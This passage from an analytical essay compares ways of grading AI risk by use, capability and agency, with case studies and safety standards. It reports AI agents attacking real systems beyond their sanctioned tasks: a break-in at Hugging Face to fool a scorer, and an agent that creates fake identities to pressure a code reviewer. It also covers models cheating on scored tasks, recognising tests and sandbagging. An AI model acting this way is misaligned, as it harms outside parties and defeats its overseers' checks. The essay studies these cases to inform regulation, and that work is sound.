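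Efficacy, the remaining dimension on the scales, would have been rated too low. The companies had designed a closed, simulated environment, where even an agent with substantial impact is rated only E.2. Once the agents reached real systems, E.3 or E.4 would have been more accurate. An assessor who accepts a developer's description of a sandbox can make much the same mistake as a regulator who accepts a provider's description of a product's purpose.

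Autonomy and tool access also do not explain why agents in similar conditions behaved differently. About 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack on Hugging Face. Some of them may have finished their runs before it began, but others wrote that the attack was unethical and refused to take part. The agents that refused would have received the same agency grade as those that attacked.

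### Propensity

These agents differ in their propensity, or what they tend to do, as distinct from what they can do. A locksmith can break into most of the houses on his street, but his neighbours have little to fear if he almost never wants to.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, came across differences in propensity by accident. In July it gave agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full abilities. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world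 harm.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but these totals slightly exaggerate the difference because Mythos 5 had more runs. Sol's two actions came from the same run, so the other nine runs must have been Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
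| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

If Mythos 5 and Sol had the same true rate and every run were independent, a gap at least this large would occur only about 2 percent of the time (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. Most of the actions were also part of a sustained effort by a single agent. The data suggest Mythos 5 had a higher propensity for such actions in this test, but they are too few and too closely connected to show how much higher.

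Propensity depends on the conditions as well as the model. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure during hacking exercises. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Impossible tasks seem to have made this behavior more likely. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

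False information about the environment may also matter, although it does not fully explain Claude's behaviour. Anthropic at first considered the breaches closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models in its prompts that they were offline, but it later changed its assessment. When Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model still took offensive actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 responded more to permission, and attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it lacked authorisation.

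Newer models are not necessarily more prone to do harm. In Anthropic's simulated version of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. An important weakness of this evidence is that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated.

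None of the three schemes uses propensity as its main variable. Propensity mostly affects the chance of failure, so graders need to consider it together with severity and exposure. A product can have a much lower propensity than the test version and still cause more total harm. Suppose an agent attacks outsiders in one test run in ten but only one ordinary run in a thousand. A company that performs 1,000 test runs should expect 100 attacks, while customers who perform ten million ordinary runs should expect 10,000.

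### High autonomy with little harm

Some systems, such as AlphaGo and factory robots that work behind fences, act largely by themselves and do little harm. The robots become dangerous when people go inside the fence. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths in 26 years. Many of the fatal blows occurred during robot maintenance.

These two examples count against grading risk by autonomy alone, but not against grading it by a broader measure of agency, because neither scores high on that measure. Waymo's driverless cars are a better test of the broader measure, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade them near the top for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and the cars already carry passengers through ordinary traffic.

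Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared the crash rates of Waymo's cars and human drivers in a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They counted Waymo crashes on trips with nobody behind the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, up to January 2025. They calculated the human crash rate from police reports and mileage estimates for the same areas. They limited the comparison to ordinary streets and adjusted the human rate for where Waymo's cars did most of their driving.

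The Waymo cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 39 to 99 percent, so there is good evidence of a reduction, but its size is uncertain. Crashes that injured pedestrians were 92 percent less common, and injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 percent less common.

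Waymo employees did the study, but the company must report its crashes to the federal regulator, which makes the basic counts easier to check. The human rate is less certain because people do not report every crash to the police. The comparison is with human drivers in general, including drunk and tired ones, and it does not cover motorways or cities with long, snowy winters. The study also cannot show much about deaths because, at the American average of about 1.3 per 100 million miles, one would expect only about 0.7 deaths over 56.7 million miles.

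Within these limits, the study is good evidence that a system can have high agency and cause little harm. A human driver might correct the software's mistakes, but also makes mistakes of their own. If the software makes few enough errors, removing the driver reduces harm overall. A scale that always rates more autonomy as more dangerous would leave out this benefit.

Someone who grades by agency can reply that a high grade means a system needs scrutiny, and that scrutiny may explain Waymo's record. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and carrying paying passengers, and it can withdraw them. In October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a Waymo rival. The robotaxi dragged her along the road, and the state suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later.

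The reply is persuasive because Waymo's cars have operated under more than ordinary precautions, so their record does not show that the high grade was a false alarm. But the reply doesn't prove that the grade was right either, since it is equally consistent with a safe record and a dangerous one. Comparing Cruise with Waymo provides a partial test. Their cars would have had similar agency grades and operated under the same state rules, but the companies had very different regulatory histories. The cars' agency gave California a good reason to inspect both companies, but the state could not have used it to decide which one to stop.

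The table compares the agents with the three older kinds of system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel graded the agency of AlphaGo and Waymo. The other grades are estimates, made as if the EU AI Act and the frontier frameworks had applied. A driverless car falls under the Act's product-safety route, but vehicle law would set most of its requirements.

| System | Grade by use | Grade by capability | Grade by agency | Harm |
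|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | Outside Annex III; testing exclusion probably covers the internal model | No published cyber level; not officially Critical in July | High: A.4, GC.4, G.3; E.2 in the planned sandbox, E.3 to E.4 outside it | Serious breach; some private data copied |
| Claude models in Anthropic's evaluations | Outside Annex III; probably excluded as pre-market testing | No cyber threshold in version 3.4 of the policy | High: A.4, GC.4, G.3; E.2 in the planned simulation, E.3 to E.4 outside it | Three organisations breached, plus a fourth incident found later |
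| OpenAI agent at the Medicare portal | Outside Annex III; research and testing exclusions uncertain | No published cyber level | High except for efficacy: A.4, E.2 to E.3, GC.4, G.3 | Minor: aggregate statistics and file names |
| AlphaGo | Minimal risk | Below every threshold | Mostly low: A.3, E.1, GC.2, G.1 | None known |
| Fenced factory robot | Depends on product-safety law | Below every threshold | High autonomy only: A.4, E.3, GC.1, G.1 | Rare deaths, many during maintenance |
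| Waymo's driverless car | High-risk product, mostly under vehicle law | Below every threshold | High except for generality: A.4, E.4, GC.4, G.2 | Fewer injury crashes than human drivers |

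## How reliably each variable can be measured

An assessor could give OpenAI's agents E.2 or E.4 for efficacy, depending on whether they trusted the company's description of its sandbox. A regulator needs a grade that different assessors would reach independently, that is available before anyone is harmed, and that the company can't lower without making the system safer.

### Real products under the AI Act

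The AI Act's list of high-risk uses can be hard to apply to ordinary business software. In *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, assessed 106 systems for functions such as accounting, marketing and personnel. Working from drafts of the Act, it graded 19 as high-risk, 44 as low-risk and one as possibly prohibited, but could not classify the other 42. The high-risk share could therefore have been between 18 and 58 percent, whereas the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent.

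The uncertainty varied by business function. Nine of the ten personnel systems were clearly high-risk, because the drafts named recruitment, but the classification of seven of the ten accounting systems was unclear. It was also unclear whether a company that looks for money laundering because the law requires it is acting on behalf of the police, and whether software that predicts when a machine will break down counts as a safety component if it is not part of the machine.

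The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* acknowledges that some of the uncertainty came from thin descriptions of the systems rather than from the law. The initiative's discussions with EU institutions also suggested that most of the unclear cases could be low-risk.

A later study, the appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, applied the final Act to 628 German start-ups and graded each by its riskiest product. It graded 142 as high-risk and could not classify 69, or 11 percent. Depending on how the unclear cases were resolved, between 23 and 34 percent of the start-ups would be high-risk, a much narrower range than in 2023. The two samples contained different products, so the clearer wording of the final Act may explain only part of the improvement.

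Five language models voted on the class of each use, and two people then checked the result. The models' label matched the final one for 89.6 percent of the classified start-ups. In nearly all the mismatches, the models graded a low-risk firm as high-risk, which happened with 49 firms. They missed none of the firms the reviewers considered high-risk. However, the reviewers were checking labels the models had already assigned, which may have made them more likely to agree. The appliedAI Institute for Europe does not report how often the two reviewers agreed with each other.

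People who build AI systems also struggle with the categories. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, gave 78 employees of a large industrial company a web tool that turned the Act's rules into a series of questions. In the main round, 21 of 67 participants had difficulty with particular questions, nine of them with the one about other EU product laws. In the pilot, several people misread the question on prohibited practices and considered how their system might be misused rather than its intended use. Each participant classified their own system, so the results cannot show whether two people would give the same system the same grade.

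Smaller studies come closer to testing agreement. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions* (2024) compared a language model's grades for 138 possible uses of AI in phones and wearable devices with grades from two of its authors, and they matched in 85 percent of cases. Such a figure can overstate reliability, because assessors sometimes agree by chance. If two assessors each labeled 80 percent of systems low-risk and 20 percent high-risk at random, they would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 percent. Agreement of 85 percent would then be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, since (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) is about 0.53.

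Legal experts also disagree when they apply the Act. In *AIReg-Bench* (2025), three legal experts read each extract from a system's technical documents and rated how likely it was to comply with an article of the Act. Their agreement was moderate, "though too low for drawing strong conclusions". They were judging compliance with the duties, which may be harder than choosing a risk class. None of the three larger studies tested the classes directly by giving several trained assessors the same detailed descriptions and keeping their answers separate.

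### The provider's control over purpose

A company can grade a product by use earlier than by capability or agency, because it can decide what the product is for before it writes any code. But an early grade may not last. Schnitzer and colleagues found that people often struggled to classify systems that were still in development or had many functions.

A more serious weakness is that the provider controls the stated purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts software that grades university students, which is high-risk, with similar software in a language-learning app that leads to no qualification, which is not high-risk. A company could therefore sell an essay grader as a practice tool and say little when lecturers start using it for real marks.

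This manipulation at least leaves evidence, because an authority can compare advertisements, instructions and contracts with what customers do. Even so, under the Commission's draft, the maker of the essay grader could keep the product's low risk grade as long as the maker's own materials consistently described it as a practice tool.

Exemptions leave more to the provider's judgment. Gasiola and colleagues read Article 6(3) as asking the provider to assess the risk of its particular system, with the four listed conditions as signs that the risk is low. The Commission's draft treats those conditions as the whole test. A company that prefers the broader reading has to choose how to estimate probability, and its estimate can be cautious or optimistic. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would make it easier to spot a choice that merely suits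 the company.

### One model, several scores

Capability test results can vary widely with the scoring method, even though expressing them as numbers can make them look more objective than legal categories. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

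In an invented example, a model attempts a long task ten times. It succeeds honestly in four attempts, fails honestly in three and cheats in three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent (4 ÷ 7) if the assessor excludes those attempts, and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The time horizon depends on where the success rate crosses 50 percent, so the scoring rule determines whether this task falls within the model's horizon.

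A customer who wants working software should count cheating as failure, because the job is not done, but someone assessing danger has a reason to give it some credit, because finding a way around the rules can take real skill. The cheating was also informative, since a month later GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents were again trying to fool a scorer.

The software around a model can affect its measured capability as much as the scoring method does. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments that people can solve but that were long very hard for AI systems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026 (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, the software that passes information between the model and the environment, and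 99.9 percent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing which information stays available to the model during a long task.

The foundation treats the lower figure as the fair comparison between companies because it comes from a harness that does not favour any provider. The higher figure is more relevant to a capability threshold, because an attacker has no reason to limit the model by using a neutral harness. Even the higher figure reflects only the best harness so far, and someone may build a better one after the model's release. Measured capability therefore depends on the tools and the scoring rule as well as the model, and a grade that names only the model is incomplete.

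Such large differences do not always affect the grade. If a developer had to add safeguards at a time horizon of eight hours, all three of METR's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol would lead to the same decision, but at a threshold of 40 hours they would not. When the figures would lead to different decisions, the developer can act on the highest credible score, though this leads to more false alarms.

Tests of safeguards are fragile too. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs, and that engineers then test whether a system meets that limit. Under this procedure, a company could no longer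 choose the unit or the pass mark after seeing its results.

The proposal works best for moderate limits on the failure rate. To show with 95 percent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 cases, a tester using simple random sampling needs about 3,000 cases in a row without a failure. For a limit of one in a billion, the tester needs about three billion. The statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend reduces these numbers by making assumptions about how a model's confidence scores vary, but the assumptions do not hold for every kind of input. The method also covers only ordinary errors, not deliberate attacks, which are the main concern of many capability thresholds.

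### Models that recognise tests

A capability test can also give a misleading result if the model detects that it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets came from tests or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83 percent of the time. The human comparison group scored 0.92. Both models and people were better at recognising tests of agents than tests of chatbots.

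Those models are now old, and later ones have also recognised tests without being asked to look for them. Anthropic reported in its September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model said it suspected a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Newer models also recognised the simulation in Anthropic's reruns of its own break-ins.

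A capability score can still be accurate when the model knows it is being tested, but it will be too low if the model holds back, which researchers call sandbagging. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) showed that GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus could, when instructed, do worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on harmless ones. The result does not show how often models do so without being instructed to.

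Test recognition is a bigger problem for measures of propensity than for measures of capability, because a model that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test will behave worse with customers than its results suggest. A company that wants a low capability score can simply give the model fewer attempts, weaker tools or less time. An outsider may find this harder to detect than a misleading advertisement, because showing that the score is too low would require a better test, which nobody has run.

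### Autonomy in code and in use

*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to grade autonomy without running the agent. An assessor reads the orchestration code, which connects a model to its tools and controls when it must ask for help. The assessor then scores the agent's possible impact and the human oversight built into it. The paper demonstrates the method on applications made with AutoGen, a framework for building agents.

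Evaluators can grade an agent by reading its code without running it, which has obvious appeal after the break-in at Hugging Face. They can also do this before the product reaches customers. But the code can show only that an approval step exists, not whether anyone reads the requests. It is even less informative about agents that write and run new code.

Evidence from real use fills some of this gap. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed how people used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and other agents built on its models. New users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. The same product can therefore have different levels of autonomy in two offices, or in one office at different times.

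Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of its turns against 5 percent for new users. They seem to have replaced routine approval with watching and stepping in, so counting approvals alone would exaggerate their loss of control. The longest uninterrupted runs grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady across model releases, which suggests that greater capability was not the only cause. These figures became available only after customers had the agent, and outsiders depend on the company to publish them.

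In *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) used public information to catalogue 67 agents available by the end of 2024. To decide what counted as an agent, they used Chan and colleagues' four characteristics and asked whether a system had meaningfully more agency than ChatGPT-4o. They also allowed themselves to include systems that did not strictly fit, but did so only for products that leading companies had announced and not yet released.

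That comparison is sensible for building a catalogue, but it sorts systems into two groups rather than grading them. The result also depends on the baseline, because an agent that stood out against ChatGPT-4o might look ordinary beside a newer chatbot. Casper and colleagues sent each developer a draft entry to correct, and 36 percent replied. Only 13 of the 67 systems had a published safety policy, and six had public results from outside safety tests, so an assessor would often have little evidence of how closely people supervise an agent.

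Many existing measures of agents also capture skill more than independence. Lassiter and Bent describe a "Tool Dexterity Index" that awards a point for the best use of a tool and deducts one for misuse and half a point for ignoring a better tool. A clumsy agent with no supervision would score badly on this index, even though it might be more dangerous than a skilful one.

No published study appears to have compared independent raters' grades of the same agents on an autonomy scale. Raters may well disagree, since Robodebt, for example, could get A.4 or A.0 depending on how strictly they read the scale. The five roles Feng and colleagues describe are easier to tell apart in theory, but raters would still have to decide whether to grade an agent's default settings, the settings most customers choose or the most permissive ones.

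### Reviewers who follow the software

A low autonomy grade often rests on the claim that a human makes the decisions. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on such oversight. He found that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them, such as noticing an algorithm's mistakes and knowing when to overrule it. He also argues that the policies can make matters worse, because having a human reviewer gives agencies an excuse to use faulty software and shifts the blame to that reviewer.

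Newer experiments support his concern about how people decide. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI. Participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured that group too in up to 90 percent of cases, although a company could truthfully say that a person had made every choice.

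Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from 80 to 20 percent.

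However, people do not always trust software more than they trust each other. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, 2023) compared advice from an algorithm with the same advice from a human expert. Participants did not follow the algorithm more readily. The civil servants took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them wary. The result is evidence against the idea that people are especially deferential to machines, but reviewers who defer to an algorithm only as much as to a human expert can still let errors through.

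Users of agents may also not know when they need to act. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they had to take over from an agent. An approval button is of little use to someone who doesn't realise the agent is waiting for a decision, or who can't judge the request.

Requiring a human to make the final decision is weak evidence that a system has low agency. The rate at which reviewers overrule the software is also a poor measure, because a low rate could mean that the software is accurate or that nobody is checking. An assessor could learn more by planting known errors among real cases and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they caught only two in ten, the system would be acting on most of its mistakes without an effective human check, even if the company's procedures required a human to approve every case. The company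 would have to keep the planted cases secret from its reviewers, and an outside body would have to choose them so that the company could not pick errors that are easy to spot.

| Variable | Earliest point of measurement | Main source of error | Easiest manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Before development, once the provider decides what to sell | Unclear legal categories and missing details about deployment | Describing the product for a lower-risk purpose than the one customers have in mind |
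| Capability | After training, with compute as a rough guide beforehand | Results that depend on tools, scoring rules and the model's effort | Testing with weaker tools or fewer attempts |
| Agency | When developers write the code that connects the model to its tools | Differences between the planned supervision and what users do | Adding a reviewer who approves almost everything |

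## Grading by several variables at once

A company can lower a system's use grade by describing the product misleadingly, or its capability grade by testing it badly, but neither trick affects the other grade. This is one reason to grade by several variables. Another is that expected harm is the product of four factors, so one very low factor can cancel out three high ones. AlphaGo chose its own moves but could affect only a board game. Robodebt had power over people's incomes, although it did only simple arithmetic.

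On this view, no single variable should be the main one. Even Mitchell and colleagues, who oppose full autonomy, write that the balance of risks and benefits at lower levels of autonomy also depends on how complex an agent's tasks are and how people are involved. Safety engineers combined variables in this way well before today's AI agents existed.

### Control and severity in a military standard

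The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, sets out how military programmes should find and reduce hazards in their equipment. Engineers assess most hazards by combining the severity of a possible accident with its probability, but they need another method for software because the chance that a particular function will fail is very hard to estimate. Most software is written for one application, so it lacks the long record of failures that a type of valve might have.

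The standard therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software has, using five categories:

1. Autonomous software controls potentially dangerous hardware, and nothing can be relied on to detect a fault and step in before an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous software also controls such hardware but leaves time for an independent safety mechanism to intervene. This category includes displays that an operator must act on immediately.
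3. Redundant fault-tolerant software gives commands that a person or another system has to complete, with several independent protections against each hazard.
4. Influential software informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident does not depend on the operator's response.
5. Software with no safety impact has no control over dangerous hardware and provides no safety information.

Severity has four categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could kill or permanently disable someone, do major irreversible damage to the environment or cost at least $10 million. A negligible accident costs less than $100,000 and causes no injury serious enough for a lost working day. Each combination of control and severity has an index:

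| Software control | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines how much checking the software needs. At index 1, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. They can skip the code analysis at index 2, and the design analysis as well at index 3. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires no analysis or testing.

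Software that steers an unmanned truck around people in a depot could cause a fatal collision, so the severity is catastrophic. If the software acts too quickly for anything to stop it, the index is 1. An independent emergency brake would put the software in the second category, but the index would stay at 1. If a remote driver had to confirm every movement and there were several independent protections, the index would be 2. If the software only suggested routes to a driver who could safely ignore them, the index would be 3.

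This matrix determines the work that engineers must do before they can assess the risk properly. The Department of Defense states that the matrix is not itself an assessment of risk. If engineers leave out the work required at index 1, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and its manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of a high risk. A presentation from the defence-industry association NDIA describes a similar practice in accident modelling, where engineers typically set the probability of a software failure to 1 if they have no analysis to support a lower figure, so skipping the analysis doesn't make the software appear safer.

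According to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*, a guide to military purchasing, programmes must assess hazards from AI and autonomous weapons through the same process. The matrix would be harder to apply to welfare software. If we adapt it to decisions about money, Robodebt falls in the autonomous row and, with A$1.763 billion in unlawful claims, far into the catastrophic column, which gives it an index of 1. That is a much better result than the scales of agency gave. But if the assessor takes one family as the unit, a debt of €30,000 counts as negligible, even if it ruins them.

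### Cars and government decisions

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, adds exposure. Engineers rate each possible malfunction in a particular driving situation on three scales. Severity runs from S1, for light or moderate injuries, to S3, for injuries that are probably or certainly fatal. Exposure runs from E1, for very rare situations, to E4, for those that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability runs from C1, where at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90 percent could.

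The three ratings determine a safety level from A to D, with D the strictest. Unless a factor is rated zero, the standard's table gives the same result as adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A, while anything lower requires only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed would get S3, E4 and C3, which total 10 and give level D. If the fault only tugged at the wheel, so that almost every driver could hold the car straight, controllability would drop to C1 and the level to B.

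Many of the steps in the ratings represent roughly a tenfold increase in risk, so adding the ratings has about the same effect as multiplying the underlying numbers. For example, E3 covers situations that take up 1 to 10 percent of driving time, and E4 covers those above 10 percent. Similarly, up to 1 percent of drivers fail to avoid the harm at C1, 1 to 10 percent at C2 and more than 10 percent at C3. The ratings leave out the chance of failure because the safety level determines how unlikely engineers have to make the failure.

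Autonomy affects this scheme through controllability. Nobody is holding the wheel in a driverless car, so the fault that tugs at it would probably be rated C3, raising the level from B to D. The car's makers would have to meet a stricter standard, but they could still put the car on the road if they met it. This approach fits Waymo's record better than a rule that treats autonomy as dangerous in itself.

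Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment applies a similar idea to government decisions. Before a federal department uses software to make or support an administrative decision, its staff answer a questionnaire about the type of decision, the data, how hard the algorithm is to explain, how vulnerable the affected people are, and whether harm would be lasting or reversible. The answers earn points, and the total places the system on one of four levels. At Levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The requirements also cover software that follows fixed rules, so a department could not avoid them by replacing a learning model with a formula like Robodebt's.

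Departments earn separate points for safeguards and consultation. If they get at least 80 percent of these points, the assessment takes 15 percent off the risk score. A system that scores 58 percent of the maximum would be in Level III, but the deduction lowers its score to 49.3 percent (0.85 × 58). That puts it in Level II, where the software may decide alone. A department's answers about safeguards can therefore remove the requirement for a human decision. That may be reasonable if the safeguards catch as many errors as a person would, but no one can tell from the questionnaire whether they do.

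### Combined schemes for AI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind grade capability and autonomy separately. They grade capability by how a system compares with skilled adults, from "emerging" to "superhuman", and by whether it can do one kind of task or many. The autonomy scale runs from tool to consultant, collaborator, expert and finally agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels of autonomy possible, but people can still choose a lower one. For example, a driving instructor may want a car with no automation even after cars can drive themselves.

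Morris and colleagues argue that both the type and the size of the risk depend on the combination of capability and agency. They associate AI used as a tool with the loss of human skills, AI used as a consultant with excessive trust and manipulation, and fully autonomous AI with misalignment and the concentration of power. A very capable model that only answers questions would therefore call for different precautions from the same model running a company's servers. However, their scheme has no scale for use, so it cannot distinguish a consultant that recommends films from one that recommends which families to investigate.

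Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority includes use among the risk factors in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a voluntary guide for organisations. The framework separates factors that affect the size of a harm from those that affect its likelihood. The size depends on the field the agent works in, the data and systems it can reach, and whether its actions are reversible. The likelihood depends on factors such as the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. The authority recommends limiting an agent's access in advance and requiring human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action.

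Banks have similar advice from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally. The FSB (2026) published a draft "menu of 12 sound practices" in June and the final version on 15 October. The Greek news site Infocom reports that the final text links the intensity of human oversight to the importance and risk of the use and to the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. The FSB also advises banks to define the specific conditions in which an agent needs human approval.

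A bank might apply this to an agent that handles customer complaints. The agent could refund a €15 fee without asking, because a mistake would cost little and the bank could correct it. It would need approval to freeze an account, since a customer who can't pay her rent may suffer before anyone corrects the error. The model and its general autonomy are the same in both cases, so a single grade for the agent would be too strict for refunds or too lax for freezing accounts.

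Explainability affects how likely errors are to be corrected, though it is not part of use, capability or agency. The Dutch childcare officials, for instance, could not trace the scores they were given, so they had little chance of spotting a bad reason for one. According to Infocom, the FSB suggests choosing a more explainable system where appropriate and feasible, or considering other controls to compensate.

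The FSB strengthened its advice on agents between June and October. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the FSB removed a line advising firms to treat AI as "synthetic employees" and said they should instead recognise that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The final report, quoted in PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026), adds that an agent's actions and capabilities can change when it gets new tools or prompts. A bank would therefore have to repeat the assessment after such changes. Under the US military standard, engineers should likewise reassess the control category of old software when it becomes part of a larger set of systems.

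More human oversight may not be possible, though. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the limits of human review at scale had already shaped the June draft. The practices also have a narrow purpose. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the FSB did not intend the draft to create an international standard or design its practices for the risks of frontier models.

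### A calculation with invented numbers

The four-factor formula can compare very different systems if someone is willing to express their harms in money. All the numbers in this example are invented and cover one year.

| System | Exposure | Chance of failure | Severity | Chance of no correction | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare score | 100,000 people | 5% | €10,000 | 0.9 | €45 million |
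| Recommender | 100 million people | 0.1% | €500 | 1 | €50 million |
| AI agent | 1,000 runs | 1% | €5 million | 0.5 | €25 million |

The recommender ranks first because of its reach, although it does the least harm to each person affected. The agent ranks last, even though one of its failures does as much harm as 500 failures of the welfare score.

Small changes can alter the ranking. If the company stops checking the agent's work, the agent's last factor rises from 0.5 to 1 and its expected harm equals the recommender's, at €50 million. If the company keeps the checks but runs the agent 3,000 times, the agent ranks first, at €75 million. If an effective appeals office reduced the welfare score's last factor to 0.4, the score's expected harm would fall to €20 million and it would rank last. None of these changes affects what the software can do or what its owners say it is for.

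The recommender ranks first on the welfare score only if the average harm is more than €450 per affected user. Nobody has measured this harm for a real platform, and the experiments on political attitudes do not provide a way to calculate it. The agent's expected harm is just as uncertain. It could lie anywhere from about €3 million to €200 million if the chance of failure, severity and chance of no correction could each be half or twice the stated value. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying which changes would reduce harm than for ranking systems.

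An average also hides rare catastrophes. Suppose one agent run in ten million causes an unstoppable disaster costing €100 billion. With 1,000 runs a year, this adds 1,000 × 10⁻⁷ × €100 billion, or €10 million, to the agent's expected harm. The total rises to €35 million, but the agent still ranks last, even though it now has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster 2,000 times as large as the recommender's expected harm.

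A regulator could deal with this by setting a separate limit on the chance of an extreme loss. If the limit were one in 100,000 a year for losses above €10 billion, the agent would exceed it tenfold, whatever its rank. This is close to the severity-first approach that Gasiola and colleagues find in the AI Act.

The totals also don't show who bears the harm. The welfare score's €45 million falls on 4,500 people who lose €10,000 each and had little money to begin with. The recommender's €50 million is spread over 100,000 people. A government could reasonably treat the welfare score as the more urgent problem, but it would be relying on a judgement about fairness, which can't be derived from the totals.

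### Judgement calls and missing weights

Each extra variable is something else assessors can disagree about. If two assessors rate four variables, agree on each 85 percent of the time, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all four only 52 percent of the time (0.85⁴). They may still reach the same overall grade, but a company that wants a lower grade can dispute any of the four ratings.

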